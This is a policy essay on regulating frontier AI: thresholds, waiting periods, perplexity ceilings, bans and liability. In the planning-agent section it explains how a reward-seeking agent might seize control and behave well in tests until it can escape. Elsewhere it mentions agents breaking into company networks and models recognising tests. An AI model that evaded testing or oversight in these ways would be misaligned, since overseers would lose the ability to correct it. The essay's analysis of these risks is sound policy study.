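Training computation is a better measure, but efficient developers can stay below the threshold. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) used for each piece of text and by the number of pieces the model is trained on. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion pieces of text for V3, its December 2024 model. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Yet V3 came close to the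 best American systems of its day on many tests. Newer models generally use more computation, but each gain in efficiency lets a developer achieve more below a fixed threshold. The EU can individually designate a model that falls below its threshold, whereas the states would have to update their definitions.

### Openly released models

The EU's systemic-risk duties apply to a developer even if it publishes its model for anyone to download, but they mostly don't apply to the people who download it. Under the Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Training a model to ignore its safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

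The Commission's power to recall a model also has little effect once thousands of people have copies. A regulator can effectively control an open model only before its release, and only if the developer is within its jurisdiction. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small downloadable models for this reason. These advocates would disagree with Sacks that the rules should exempt such models.

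### How many months behind the Chinese developers are

The EU Act applies to a Chinese company that offers its model in Europe. The American states also set their thresholds without regard to nationality, but California would struggle to fine a company that has no staff or property there. None of these laws covers a model that a Chinese developer keeps within China.

How much this matters depends on the gap in capability. In January 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 months. It combined results from many tests into one index and measured how long a Chinese model took to match each score that an American model had reached first. Using the same index, it had estimated in October 2025 that openly released models from any country were on average about three months behind the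 best models. Amodei's estimate of rarely more than 6 to 12 months is close to Epoch's average but has no published method.

All these estimates are rough. Epoch's estimate compares models that outsiders can test, so it misses any lead from models that companies use only internally, and the American lead could be larger than it looks. Some developers also tune their models to do well on published tests, which can make those models appear closer to the frontier than they are.

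A seven-month lead is enough to absorb the duties now in force, since a company can write a safety framework while it trains a model. But if American developers had to wait 90 days before using each new model to build the next, as Amodei has suggested, two waits would use up six of the seven months and a third would eliminate the lead. This assumes that Chinese developers keep their pace, but they may also slow down, because they learn partly from American models, which would be improving more slowly.

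### Whether a national mandate moves the advantage abroad

Critics of national limits argue that a law binding every American developer would only cause those developers to lose their customers and their lead to foreign competitors. Chinese companies would then be in the same position as the uncovered third developer in the earlier example.

Matthew Mittelsteadt told Reason that no American law will matter if "bad actors abroad" build a catastrophic system, and that such a law could stop good actors from using AI for defence. This objection does not depend on customers switching.

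American law can't prevent a disaster in a Chinese laboratory, but a national rule could reduce the danger from American systems whatever China does, just as the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs alone. Those systems include the most capable models and the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The law's limited reach is a much stronger objection to a long slowdown than to audits, because only the slowdown gives foreign developers time to catch up.

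Restricting market access is one way to narrow the gap. Like the American double-hull law for tankers, a rule can cover every model sold in a country, so foreign developers gain nothing there by ignoring it. Chinese companies would still be free to sell elsewhere. Open models also weaken such a rule, since a business can download one without buying anything. Governments could forbid cloud companies to host models that break the rules, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that Congress will look more closely at the hosting of Chinese open models. A hosting ban would stop large businesses more easily than individuals who run models on their own computers.

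Export controls on chips instead limit how fast developers outside the mandate can advance. Anthropic credits them, along with American and allied innovation, for democracies' substantial lead in computing power, though it concedes that Chinese models are not far behind in intelligence. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and benefits from the controls, but the basic mechanism is sound, because a developer with fewer chips can train fewer large models and serve fewer customers.

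The controls have had gaps. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of the H200, the chip at issue. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, which Commerce tried to stop with an interim rule on 16 November. A week later, it blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Even perfect controls would leave Chinese companies with the chips they already own, and more efficient training would let them do more with those chips.

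An agreement with China would address the competitive penalty directly by binding both sides. Amodei wants the United States to seek one while keeping its chip controls. He argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, so they should not give up their lead in the hope of an agreement. But keeping the controls leaves American negotiators with less to offer, since access to chips is one of the things Beijing wants most. They could still offer to slow American development, which would be valuable to China because it is several months behind. So far the two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help them contain an accident but does not limit what either country's developers may build.

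## Proposed laws that would limit AI power directly

Other proposals would restrict what developers may build, or how fast. The narrowest would make a company wait two or three months before using its newest model to help design the next one. The broadest would ban AI that exceeds human intelligence. Proposals between these two would cap AI capability, ban certain planning agents, or prohibit any AI system from gaining too much power.

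### A wait before a model helps to build the next

In November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. Developers would have to assess the risks of a powerful model before training it or using it internally. Government or licensed private testers would then examine the model and could block its release. Evaluators would work inside each company, as bank supervisors do in banks. The fourth principle would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. The fifth, which he calls pacing the frontier, would stop companies from advancing further until they met set safety thresholds, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.

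The speed limit is the most specific of the five. For 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model, a developer could not use it to make later models more capable. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that Amodei compares the limit to a control rod, which slows a nuclear reaction. The law has no text yet, but Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version does. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) quotes the company as ruling out "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". During the wait, Anthropic may still sell the new model, use it for safety research and use older models to help develop the next one.

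An inspector could check compliance with such a rule by looking at the date training ended and the logs of who ran the model afterwards and for what purpose. Embedded evaluators could see both. A risk assessment is easier to manipulate than these records. Mowshowitz doubts that a law could specify one that a determined company couldn't game, and he points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and a separate policy of its own.

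Developers could still evade the wait. One might use an almost finished model for research before the waiting period starts, or train a smaller model on the new model's answers and use that instead. A law could cover both cases, but only by naming them. A developer could also label a capability project as safety research, which is also a problem with Anthropic's own rule.

A waiting period temporarily forbids useful research that would make AI better or cheaper. VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei also suggested a much stronger measure, giving the government authority to block training or releases. A developer knows when a 75-day wait will end, but officials with this authority could block a training run until they were convinced it was safe.

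### How a wait changes a developer's lead

A hypothetical example shows why developers would want everyone to wait. Suppose a developer is 45 days ahead of its nearest rival and 180 days ahead of a foreign company that the law does not cover. Each 75-day wait delays the next model by the full 75 days, and nothing else changes.

| Models after which the developer has waited | Lead if it waits alone | Lead if the nearest rival also waits | Lead over the uncovered company |
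|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 days | 45 days | 180 days |
| 1 | 30 days behind | 45 days | 105 days |
| 2 | 105 days behind | 45 days | 30 days |
| 3 | 180 days behind | 45 days | 45 days behind |

If the developer waits alone, it falls behind its nearest rival after one model. A law that also covers that rival prevents this, but the uncovered company still gains 75 days per generation and is ahead after the third. If the wait were 14 days, the developer could wait alone for three models and still be 3 days ahead of its nearest rival, and the uncovered company would need 13 generations to overtake it. Anthropic would therefore lose much less ground under its voluntary rule than under the one it wants Congress to pass.

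The table probably overstates the delay, because researchers keep working during a wait. METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up came from AI doing AI research. Taken literally, this means that Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2, and would have risen only to 1.2 without AI's help. In 75 days at a pace of 1.2, it would do what now takes 45 days, so it would lose 30 days instead of 75. The loss from an actual wait should be smaller still, because older models could keep helping. At 30 days per model, the foreign company would need six generations to catch up.

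These figures are rough, and Freedom Bunker notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. But they also show a weakness in the proposal, because a wait that delays a developer only slightly also does little to slow recursive self-improvement. For now, its main benefit would be to give people two or three months to study a model before it influences its successor. As AI takes over more of the research, the wait will slow development more and be a greater burden on the developer, and a rival the law doesn't cover will catch up faster.

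### OpenAI's ceiling on capability

On the day Amodei published his principles, OpenAI called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers could pass each limit only after showing they had sufficient safeguards, and the limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. OpenAI wants the test for the first limit to be monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing.

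OpenAI asked for shared standards without saying they must be law, but a statute would avoid the antitrust risk of an agreement between competitors.

A ceiling needs a measure of capability. OpenAI proposes to use perplexity, together with other tests. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, by giving each possible token a probability. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it did not see during training. The more probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next, the lower its perplexity. If it always gave the right token a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. If the probability were always one quarter, its perplexity would be 4.

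OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports the logarithm of this number. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the recent model. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at scores of 0.68 to 0.7, which correspond to a probability of about 50 per cent, but he doesn't know what they will be.

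Pachocki wants developers to commit to a first limit and not pass it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If the limit were 0.70, a developer could go from 0.72 to 0.71 but could not train a model that scored 0.69 until it had the better monitor. The 0.70 figure is only an illustration. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki set no first limit or date. Altman called the ceiling a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*.

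### Whether perplexity tracks danger

Perplexity is attractive because an inspector could measure it by running a model on an agreed text. Microsoft has already run its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text, and the model scored 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the two scores are comparable only because both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests that other companies may need to report the score per byte instead of per token.

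It is much less clear that the score tracks danger. Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about, and Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. Mowshowitz accepts that mathematical ability jumped at about 0.76, but notes that everything about these models was improving at the same time, so the score may not explain the jump. A regulator might therefore set a limit at 0.70 and find that a dangerous ability had already appeared at 0.73.

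Perplexity also measures only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further and let it reason at length, which can make it far more capable without improving its score. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in score between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A ceiling set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed almost all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. Banks exploited a similar weakness in capital rules that counted a loan's size but ignored the borrower's risk.

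A ceiling would also give developers a reason to score badly. OpenAI's figures come from predicting its own internal computer code. A company could get a worse score by leaving some code out of its training data, without reducing the model's knowledge of biology. Pachocki also expects smaller gains in the score to bring larger leaps in intelligence near the limit of what anyone can predict, which would make the scores harder to interpret.

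Perplexity may still be a better measure than the ones lawmakers use now. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, considers it a much better guide than computing power alone because much of the recent acceleration in AI comes from using that power more efficiently. Perplexity scores would reflect these efficiency gains, which today's computing thresholds miss. Perplexity could therefore serve as one warning that a model needs closer examination, but developers would have several ways to get around a ceiling based on it alone.

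A ceiling on AI power prevents far more useful work than a required waiting period. It would block sales of more powerful models for medicine and mathematics as well as for cyberattacks, and customers willing to pay for those models would have to use weaker ones. Developers and customers would lose a lot even if no developer fell behind its competitors.

### A ban on long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Science, 2024), Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues propose forbidding one type of system instead of capability in general. Their rule is that "developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents, which are AI systems designed to choose plans by estimating how well each plan would achieve a goal over a long period.

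The argument starts with how developers train agents through rewards. A company might reward an agent each time it does its job well and withhold the reward when it does not. An agent that plans far enough ahead may find that it would collect more reward in the long run if nobody could withhold it. Its best plan would then include taking control away from people, even though no one asked it to.

Testing may not reveal this. A capable agent could recognise that a test gives it no real chance to escape human control, and behave well until it has one. A test that does give it a real chance is itself dangerous. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not build sufficiently capable agents, because testing can't establish that they are safe. Pachocki expects models to become better at noticing that they are being tested, which gives some support to this concern.

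This reasoning challenges most other proposals, including Amodei's, because they rely on testers to decide when a model is safe. It applies only if the agent pursues reward over a long period, and training does not always produce such an agent. But if the argument holds for even some advanced agents, a licensed tester's certificate would be little evidence that those agents are safe.

Officials would have to judge both how an agent plans and how capable it is. Cohen and colleagues want governments to control the resources needed to build dangerous agents, which would let inspectors act before such an agent existed. A developer might try to evade the ban by building an agent that plans only one day ahead, then running it every morning with notes from the day before. Together, these runs could pursue a goal for years.

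The ban would also rule out agents that customers badly want, such as those that manage a construction project or a drug trial from start to finish. Companies could still offer systems that answer questions or complete short tasks. The line between the two matters a great deal commercially because developers compete to sell agents that can work longer without help.

### The Beijing red line on power

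The Beijing red lines come closest to restricting power itself. One states that "no AI system should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". Chinese and Western scientists agreed on the red lines in March 2024 at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Signatories included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao.

The statement would require developers to demonstrate that their systems will not cross the lines. It also calls on governments to register large models and training runs, and to make access to world markets depend on meeting common standards. The last idea resembles the trade ban in the Montreal Protocol.

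The word "unduly" is hard to apply because a business owner could defend almost any acquisition by an AI agent as good business. For example, when orders double before Christmas, an agent that runs an online shop might rent ten more servers, open an account with a second payment company and negotiate an exclusive contract with a supplier. Each step increases what the agent controls, but a human manager might have done the same. An inspector would have to decide whether the shop needed ten servers or only six, and whether the agent negotiated the contract for the shop or for some purpose of its own.

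A waiting period is easier to verify than the red line because an inspector only has to check whether anyone used a given model for capability research before a given date. The inspector needs one company's records for about 75 days. To enforce the red line, someone would have to watch what every copy of every agent did for every customer, then judge each increase in power against an undefined standard.

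The wait is also less burdensome because it restricts much less. During the wait, a model could control a billion dollars or run a million copies of itself without breaking the rule, and afterwards its developer could also use it for the research that the rule had forbidden. A ban on undue power would apply permanently to all these acquisitions, including those that have nothing to do with AI research. If anyone could enforce the ban, it would prevent more of the harm that people fear.

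Lawmakers could make the red line easier to enforce by replacing "unduly" with numbers, such as a daily spending cap or a maximum number of copies. Developers would then know what to build, but would also have a reason to split one large agent into several that each stayed below the cap. Another Beijing line is already more precise. It forbids AI to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", and an inspector could ask to see the approval. But a manager who approved every request in seconds would comply with the wording while exercising little control.

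### A ban on superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams reports that the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations exist. Casar said its purpose is to "ban AI too powerful for humans to control".

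His description and the ban's reported standard measure different things. A chess program surpasses every person at chess, but its owner can control it by switching it off. An agent with ordinary human abilities might escape control if thousands of copies worked together. Any ban based on intelligence must specify which abilities count and whether a system has to exceed people in one field or in nearly all of them. A one-field standard would already make some of today's models illegal, while a standard requiring all fields would let a developer argue that a model was still allowed because it failed at some obscure task.

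A second problem is that developers often learn what a model can do only after building it. If inspectors waited for proof of superintelligence, they would find out too late. They would have to stop training runs earlier, based on a proxy such as computing power or perplexity, and their decisions would be subject to that proxy's weaknesses.

The temporary pause is easier to enforce than the permanent ban. Inspectors inside a data centre could tell whether a large training run was under way without judging how intelligent the result would be. Developers might respond by moving the work abroad, splitting it into smaller runs or describing it as an update to an existing product. The pause would also stop research on better models for medicine and on safety techniques that need them. American developers would not lose ground to each other by complying, but the pause would sacrifice more overall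 than any of the other proposals and give uncovered companies the most time to catch up.

### Whether the rules would protect the largest companies

Sacks sees "regulatory capture" in Amodei's plan, meaning that an industry controls its own regulation and uses it for its own benefit. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, but that the plan "does not work at all for the long tail of small custom models" that businesses use. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, likewise told his followers that rules for laboratories with large legal teams let established companies write those rules and shut out newcomers.

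The charge applies more to audits and embedded evaluators than to a wait, because a wait requires few staff and would cover only models that advance the frontier. A business that adapts a small model to read its invoices would not have to wait. Sacks's point about custom models therefore supports drafting the law narrowly, but it is a weak reason to reject a wait for frontier models.

A wait could also raise rivals' costs because it restarts with each new model, so it slows developers that improve their models often more than others. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. If each counted as advancing the frontier, each would start a new wait, while a rival that put the same improvements into one model would wait once. Developers would then have a reason to make fewer, larger jumps in capability, which are harder to study safely.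 A limit on how much capability may grow in a year would avoid this, but it would need a reliable measure of capability.

Amodei acknowledged in September that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture when it asks for rules. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but thinks the company's lobbying deserves more attention than Amodei's essays. By Bullock's account, Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei has since promised to make his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock proposes writing the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

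Whether Anthropic supports a bill limiting AI power would be a better test of its sincerity than guessing Amodei's motives. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think an earlier Anthropic proposal was a genuine call to slow down. He may be right, but an insincere company could publish the same essay as a sincere one, and would be less likely to support a bill that was costly to it.

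### Who would control the regulator

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. An agency that can block any training run might favour a politically friendly company, or keep a capable model for the government while denying it to everyone else. The danger is realistic, since the federal government used powers meant for other purposes to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June.

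The proposals differ in how much discretion they give officials. A fixed wait of 75 days gives them almost none, because the same period applies to every company and ends automatically. The agency's ability to extend the wait gives them more, and a power to block models that seem unsafe gives them more still. Officials who could punish "undue" power would have the most discretion, since any successful agent might qualify. Written criteria, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal to a court would reduce the risk of abuse, but would also give a company time to argue while a dangerous model stayed in use.

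A regulator with too little power would leave each company unsure about its rivals. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that any decision to improve AI capabilities rapidly should need a responsible third party's approval, partly because that approval would assure each company that the others were behaving responsibly. This assurance could matter more than the threat of punishment in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where two firms would both hold back if each expected the other to.

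### Whether pacing is too weak

Critics who fear AI more than Amodei does say that his plan would allow the danger to continue. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said that nothing in it would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Häggström, who wants development to stop, compares Anthropic's 14-day rule to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. To show how little delay the rule would add, he supposes that AI becomes extremely dangerous six model generations after full self-improvement begins. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days, while six 75-day waits would add 450 days, or about 15 months.

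Whether 15 months is enough depends on how long safety research needs. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small will require many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks a slowdown in the United States alone can't provide enough time. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

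Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and delay would postpone the benefits. The first reason would no longer apply if China paused too, so Mowshowitz wants Amodei to state whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about what China might accept; otherwise, they disagree about whether companies can build very powerful AI safely at all, which better enforcement would not settle.

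Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, where Lifland also works, doubt that officials can judge models one at a time, because nobody knows how to reliably predict what a model might do. They warn that companies could continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This objection applies strongly to release tests and capability thresholds, but less to the wait, which doesn't require anyone to certify that a model is safe. However, the wait ends whether or not the evaluators have understood the model.

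### Critics who doubt the danger

Other critics reject the reason for these limits. Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI research laboratory, has long argued that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence. In 2023 he told the Financial Times that regulating AI research and development would be "incredibly counterproductive", and he accused companies that asked for it of seeking regulatory capture.

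In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic laws, and that laws based on the fear of superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. For example, a ceiling on capability could leave a few approved companies in charge of the best permitted models, which would worsen inequality.

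The events of 2026 count against the most relaxed version of this view. One company's agents broke into another company's systems, and METR found that AI was already speeding up AI research. Neither proves that superintelligence is near, but these agents could cause serious damage even if LeCun is right about language models. One can therefore argue for monitoring and limiting them without assuming that they will ever surpass people at everything.

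The sceptics' argument is much stronger against some proposals than others. If they are right, a permanent ban would give up decades of useful technology to prevent something that was never going to happen, while a 75-day wait would delay some research by a few weeks per model. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to prioritize reducing uncertainty about AI, and Amodei's risk assessments and embedded evaluators could help with that even if the danger proved small.

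## Liability for harm done by AI

Liability makes a developer pay for the harm its systems cause but, unlike a waiting period or a ceiling, lets it decide whether to limit them. If unrestricted systems do more harm, a developer that drops its limits pays more in damages, so keeping them can become cheaper.

In the two-developer example, a developer gained 10 by dropping its limit. Suppose its unrestricted system also causes an expected 40 in harm to the public. If the developer has to pay for all the harm, it loses a net 30 by dropping the limit, so it keeps the limit even if its rival doesn't, and no official has to decide what the limit should be. But victims have to find out which system harmed them, go to court and win. If they recover only a fifth of their losses, the developer pays 8, which is less than the 10 it gains, so it drops the limit.

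Victims' compensation depends partly on the legal rule. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, illustrates strict liability with a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off your hand and rubble that hits you when someone blasts dynamite nearby. A safe harbour protects any company that meets certain conditions, either from lawsuits altogether or from the stricter of two liability rules.

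### Companies that cannot pay

Liability deters much less when the harm exceeds the company's assets. Suppose a system has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in harm, and a restriction costing $0.5 billion would remove the risk. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the restriction is worth twice what it costs. But a developer with assets of $20 billion can lose only $20 billion. Its own expected loss is 1 per cent of that, or $0.2 billion, so it won't spend $0.5 billion to avoid it.

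Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay in full "judgment-proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) showed that judgment-proof companies take too little care and start too many dangerous projects. One of his examples is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

In the AI example, the restriction would pay for itself only if the developer had more than $50 billion in assets. A rival worth $200 billion would face the full $1 billion expected loss, so it would spend the $0.5 billion on the restriction. A developer with less than $50 billion could then skip the restriction and undercut the larger company. Liability can therefore bring back the competitive penalty for the company with the most to lose in court. A foreign developer with no assets in the country that a court could seize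 is also judgment-proof, whatever it owns at home.

Shavell found that this problem is less severe under negligence. Suppose a cheaper precaution costs $0.1 billion and lowers the chance of disaster from 1 to 0.6 per cent. Under strict liability, it reduces the $20 billion developer's expected loss by 0.4 per cent of its assets, or $0.08 billion, so the developer doesn't take it. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing even if disaster strikes. It saves the full $0.2 billion in expected liability, so it takes the precaution, provided it expects courts to accept this as reasonable care.

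Lawmakers could instead require developers to own enough to pay for any disaster they might cause. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can shut out companies that ought to be allowed to operate. A start-up might be able to pay the $1 billion expected cost of its risk but not have the $100 billion in assets needed to meet the requirement. Only a few of the largest technology companies could meet it, and they would welcome having fewer competitors.

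### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could make smaller companies face the full risk. If the law made the developer insure against the whole $100 billion, a fair premium would be $1 billion without the restriction and almost nothing with it. The restriction would then cost the developer $0.5 billion but save it almost $1 billion in premiums.

This works only if the insurer can tell whether the restriction is in place. If it can't, it charges the same either way, and the developer saves nothing by restricting its system. Shavell shows that compulsory insurance can then make matters worse, because a fully insured company no longer risks even its own assets. He expects insurers to find it easier to check a safety device than to check how well a company trains its staff. Port inspectors found the same with tankers. But software limits are easy to change after an inspection, so an AI developer's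 insurer would need continuous access to the system.

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil, a law professor, says he wants the compulsory insurance to grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer would need a policy based on the model's expected capabilities before training it, and one based on its measured capabilities before releasing it. If no insurer would sell the developer a policy it could afford, it could not train or release the model. Weil hopes insurers will be more cautious than developers whose managers underestimate the danger.

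Insurers would then in effect decide which models companies may build, which is close to licensing. The requirement could even amount to a ban if insurers won't sell enough coverage. The developer in the example would need 200 times as much as the $500 million that an American nuclear plant can buy at most from private insurers.

### Damages for near misses

Weil's other main proposal deals with disasters too large to insure, including those that would leave nobody to sue. He wants courts to charge developers for the risk of such disasters when something smaller goes wrong, through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of the victim's compensation.

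In the example, the developer faces only $0.2 billion of the $1 billion expected loss, which leaves $0.8 billion uncovered. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance of a smaller accident, in which an agent breaks into one company's network and does $10 million in damage. If a court would add $8 billion in punitive damages for that accident, the developer's expected loss would rise by a tenth of that, or $0.8 billion, which makes up the shortfall. If the restriction prevents both kinds of accident, it is now worth buying. But if the chance of the smaller accident were 1 per cent, the punitive damages would have to be $80 billion, more than the developer could pay.

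Weil accepts that his scheme works poorly if developers expect few near misses. He also worries that companies will prevent the small accidents that get them sued and do little about the large ones. For instance, they might train agents never to enter another company's network without making those agents any easier to shut down. He would therefore make the damages depend heavily on whether precautions against the small accident also reduce the risk of the large one. A jury would find this hard to judge, since researchers disagree about it.

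American law would also have to change. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and $8 billion in punitive damages would be 800 times $10 million in compensation. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change. Under a statute, developers would also know what to expect, whereas the first lawsuits could take years, during which developers would train several generations of models.

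### Stricter rules for more powerful systems

In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, proposes a liability rule that depends on how powerful a system is. Companies would face strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Victims could collect full damages from any one of the companies responsible, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. Judges could also order a company to stop dangerous work before it caused harm.

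A developer could avoid the strict rule by building a weaker system. If the system were narrow, passive or less capable than human experts, victims would have to prove fault, as they do now. The same would apply to small models and to models that their developers could show were safe and controllable. A company would therefore have a reason to limit its system's power even if the system never hurt anyone, because a rival that made its agent more autonomous would take on a much larger legal risk.

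Some systems are easy to classify. Aguirre would not apply the strict rule to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but does little else, or to self-driving cars, which act on their own but only drive.

Passivity is harder to establish. Aguirre counts a model as autonomous if someone can easily make it carry out long tasks. A start-up can do that with most capable chatbots by adding software that lets them use tools and prompts them to continue. The original developer would then face strict liability for a model it sold as passive. If the law ignored such additions, every developer would sell a passive model and let its customers make it autonomous.

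The test for intelligence is whether a model matches human experts at the tasks it does best. Aguirre judges that OpenAI's o3 passed it in 2025. The agents that frontier developers sell today are also general and work for hours without help, so strict liability would apply to all of them at once. The categories would be hard to apply to smaller and more specialised systems, but they would put the leading competitors under the same rule.

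Once an agent is in the strict category, however, its developer gains nothing from limits too small to take the agent out of it. The same rule applies to an agent that controls $1 million and one that controls $1 billion. The second can do more damage, but the larger potential bill would deter only a company that could pay it. Aguirre concedes that liability is "not the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risk". He wants it mainly because legislators could introduce it much faster than they could set up a regulator.

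### How nuclear operators share the bill

Congress faced the judgment-proof problem in the 1950s, when no utility could pay for the worst possible nuclear accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what the industry would have to pay. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each plant site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors contribute up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion together. A surcharge can bring the total to about $16.3 billion. Beyond that, the owners owe nothing, and Congress decides whether to pay the rest. In return for the cap, owners give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation.

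A nuclear plant owner can owe about $166 million for each reactor it owns after an accident at another company's plant, so it has a reason to care how its competitors operate. Owners also inspect one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which is consistent with that incentive. If ten AI developers each had to contribute up to $5 billion after any one of them caused a disaster, they would have the same reason to worry about a rival that dropped its limits, and victims could claim up to $50 billion.

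The Act gives an owner less reason to be careful at its own plant, because after an accident there the owner contributes no more per reactor than every other owner. Its insurance premium adds little incentive. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a single-reactor site at about $1.1 million in 2025, so even an owner charged double for poor safety would pay only another $1.1 million a year. The prospect of losing the reactor is probably a much stronger deterrent.

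Nobody knows how the Act has affected safety. The first layer of insurance has been enough to cover the damage to the public from every accident so far. The largest payout, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, was about $71 million. But over the same period the federal government licensed and inspected every reactor, and the industry began to inspect itself. With so few serious accidents, it is almost impossible to separate the effects of inspection and licensing from those of the Act, or to tell whether the cap on liability made owners less careful.

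Critics call the cap a subsidy, because owners don't insure against the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors in Japan, has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public. For a similar accident in the United States, the industry would owe at most $47.8 billion. The cap is even lower for very small reactors. A plant with six reactors of 77 megawatts each would need a single policy of no more than $74 million, and its total liability would be capped at $560 million.

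*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. But a release of radiation has a known source, whereas with AI, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what even counts as an incident for insurance. A cap would also not solve the problem of deterrence. It gives victims a more certain source of money, but the owner, like Shavell's judgment-proof company, has little to lose from harm above the cap.

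### The European directive

The European Union has made software companies easier to sue, whether or not their systems are powerful. Its new product liability directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. Software, including AI, now counts as a product, whether customers install it or use it online. The manufacturer is also liable for defects that arise from later updates, or from what the system learns, while the product remains under its control.

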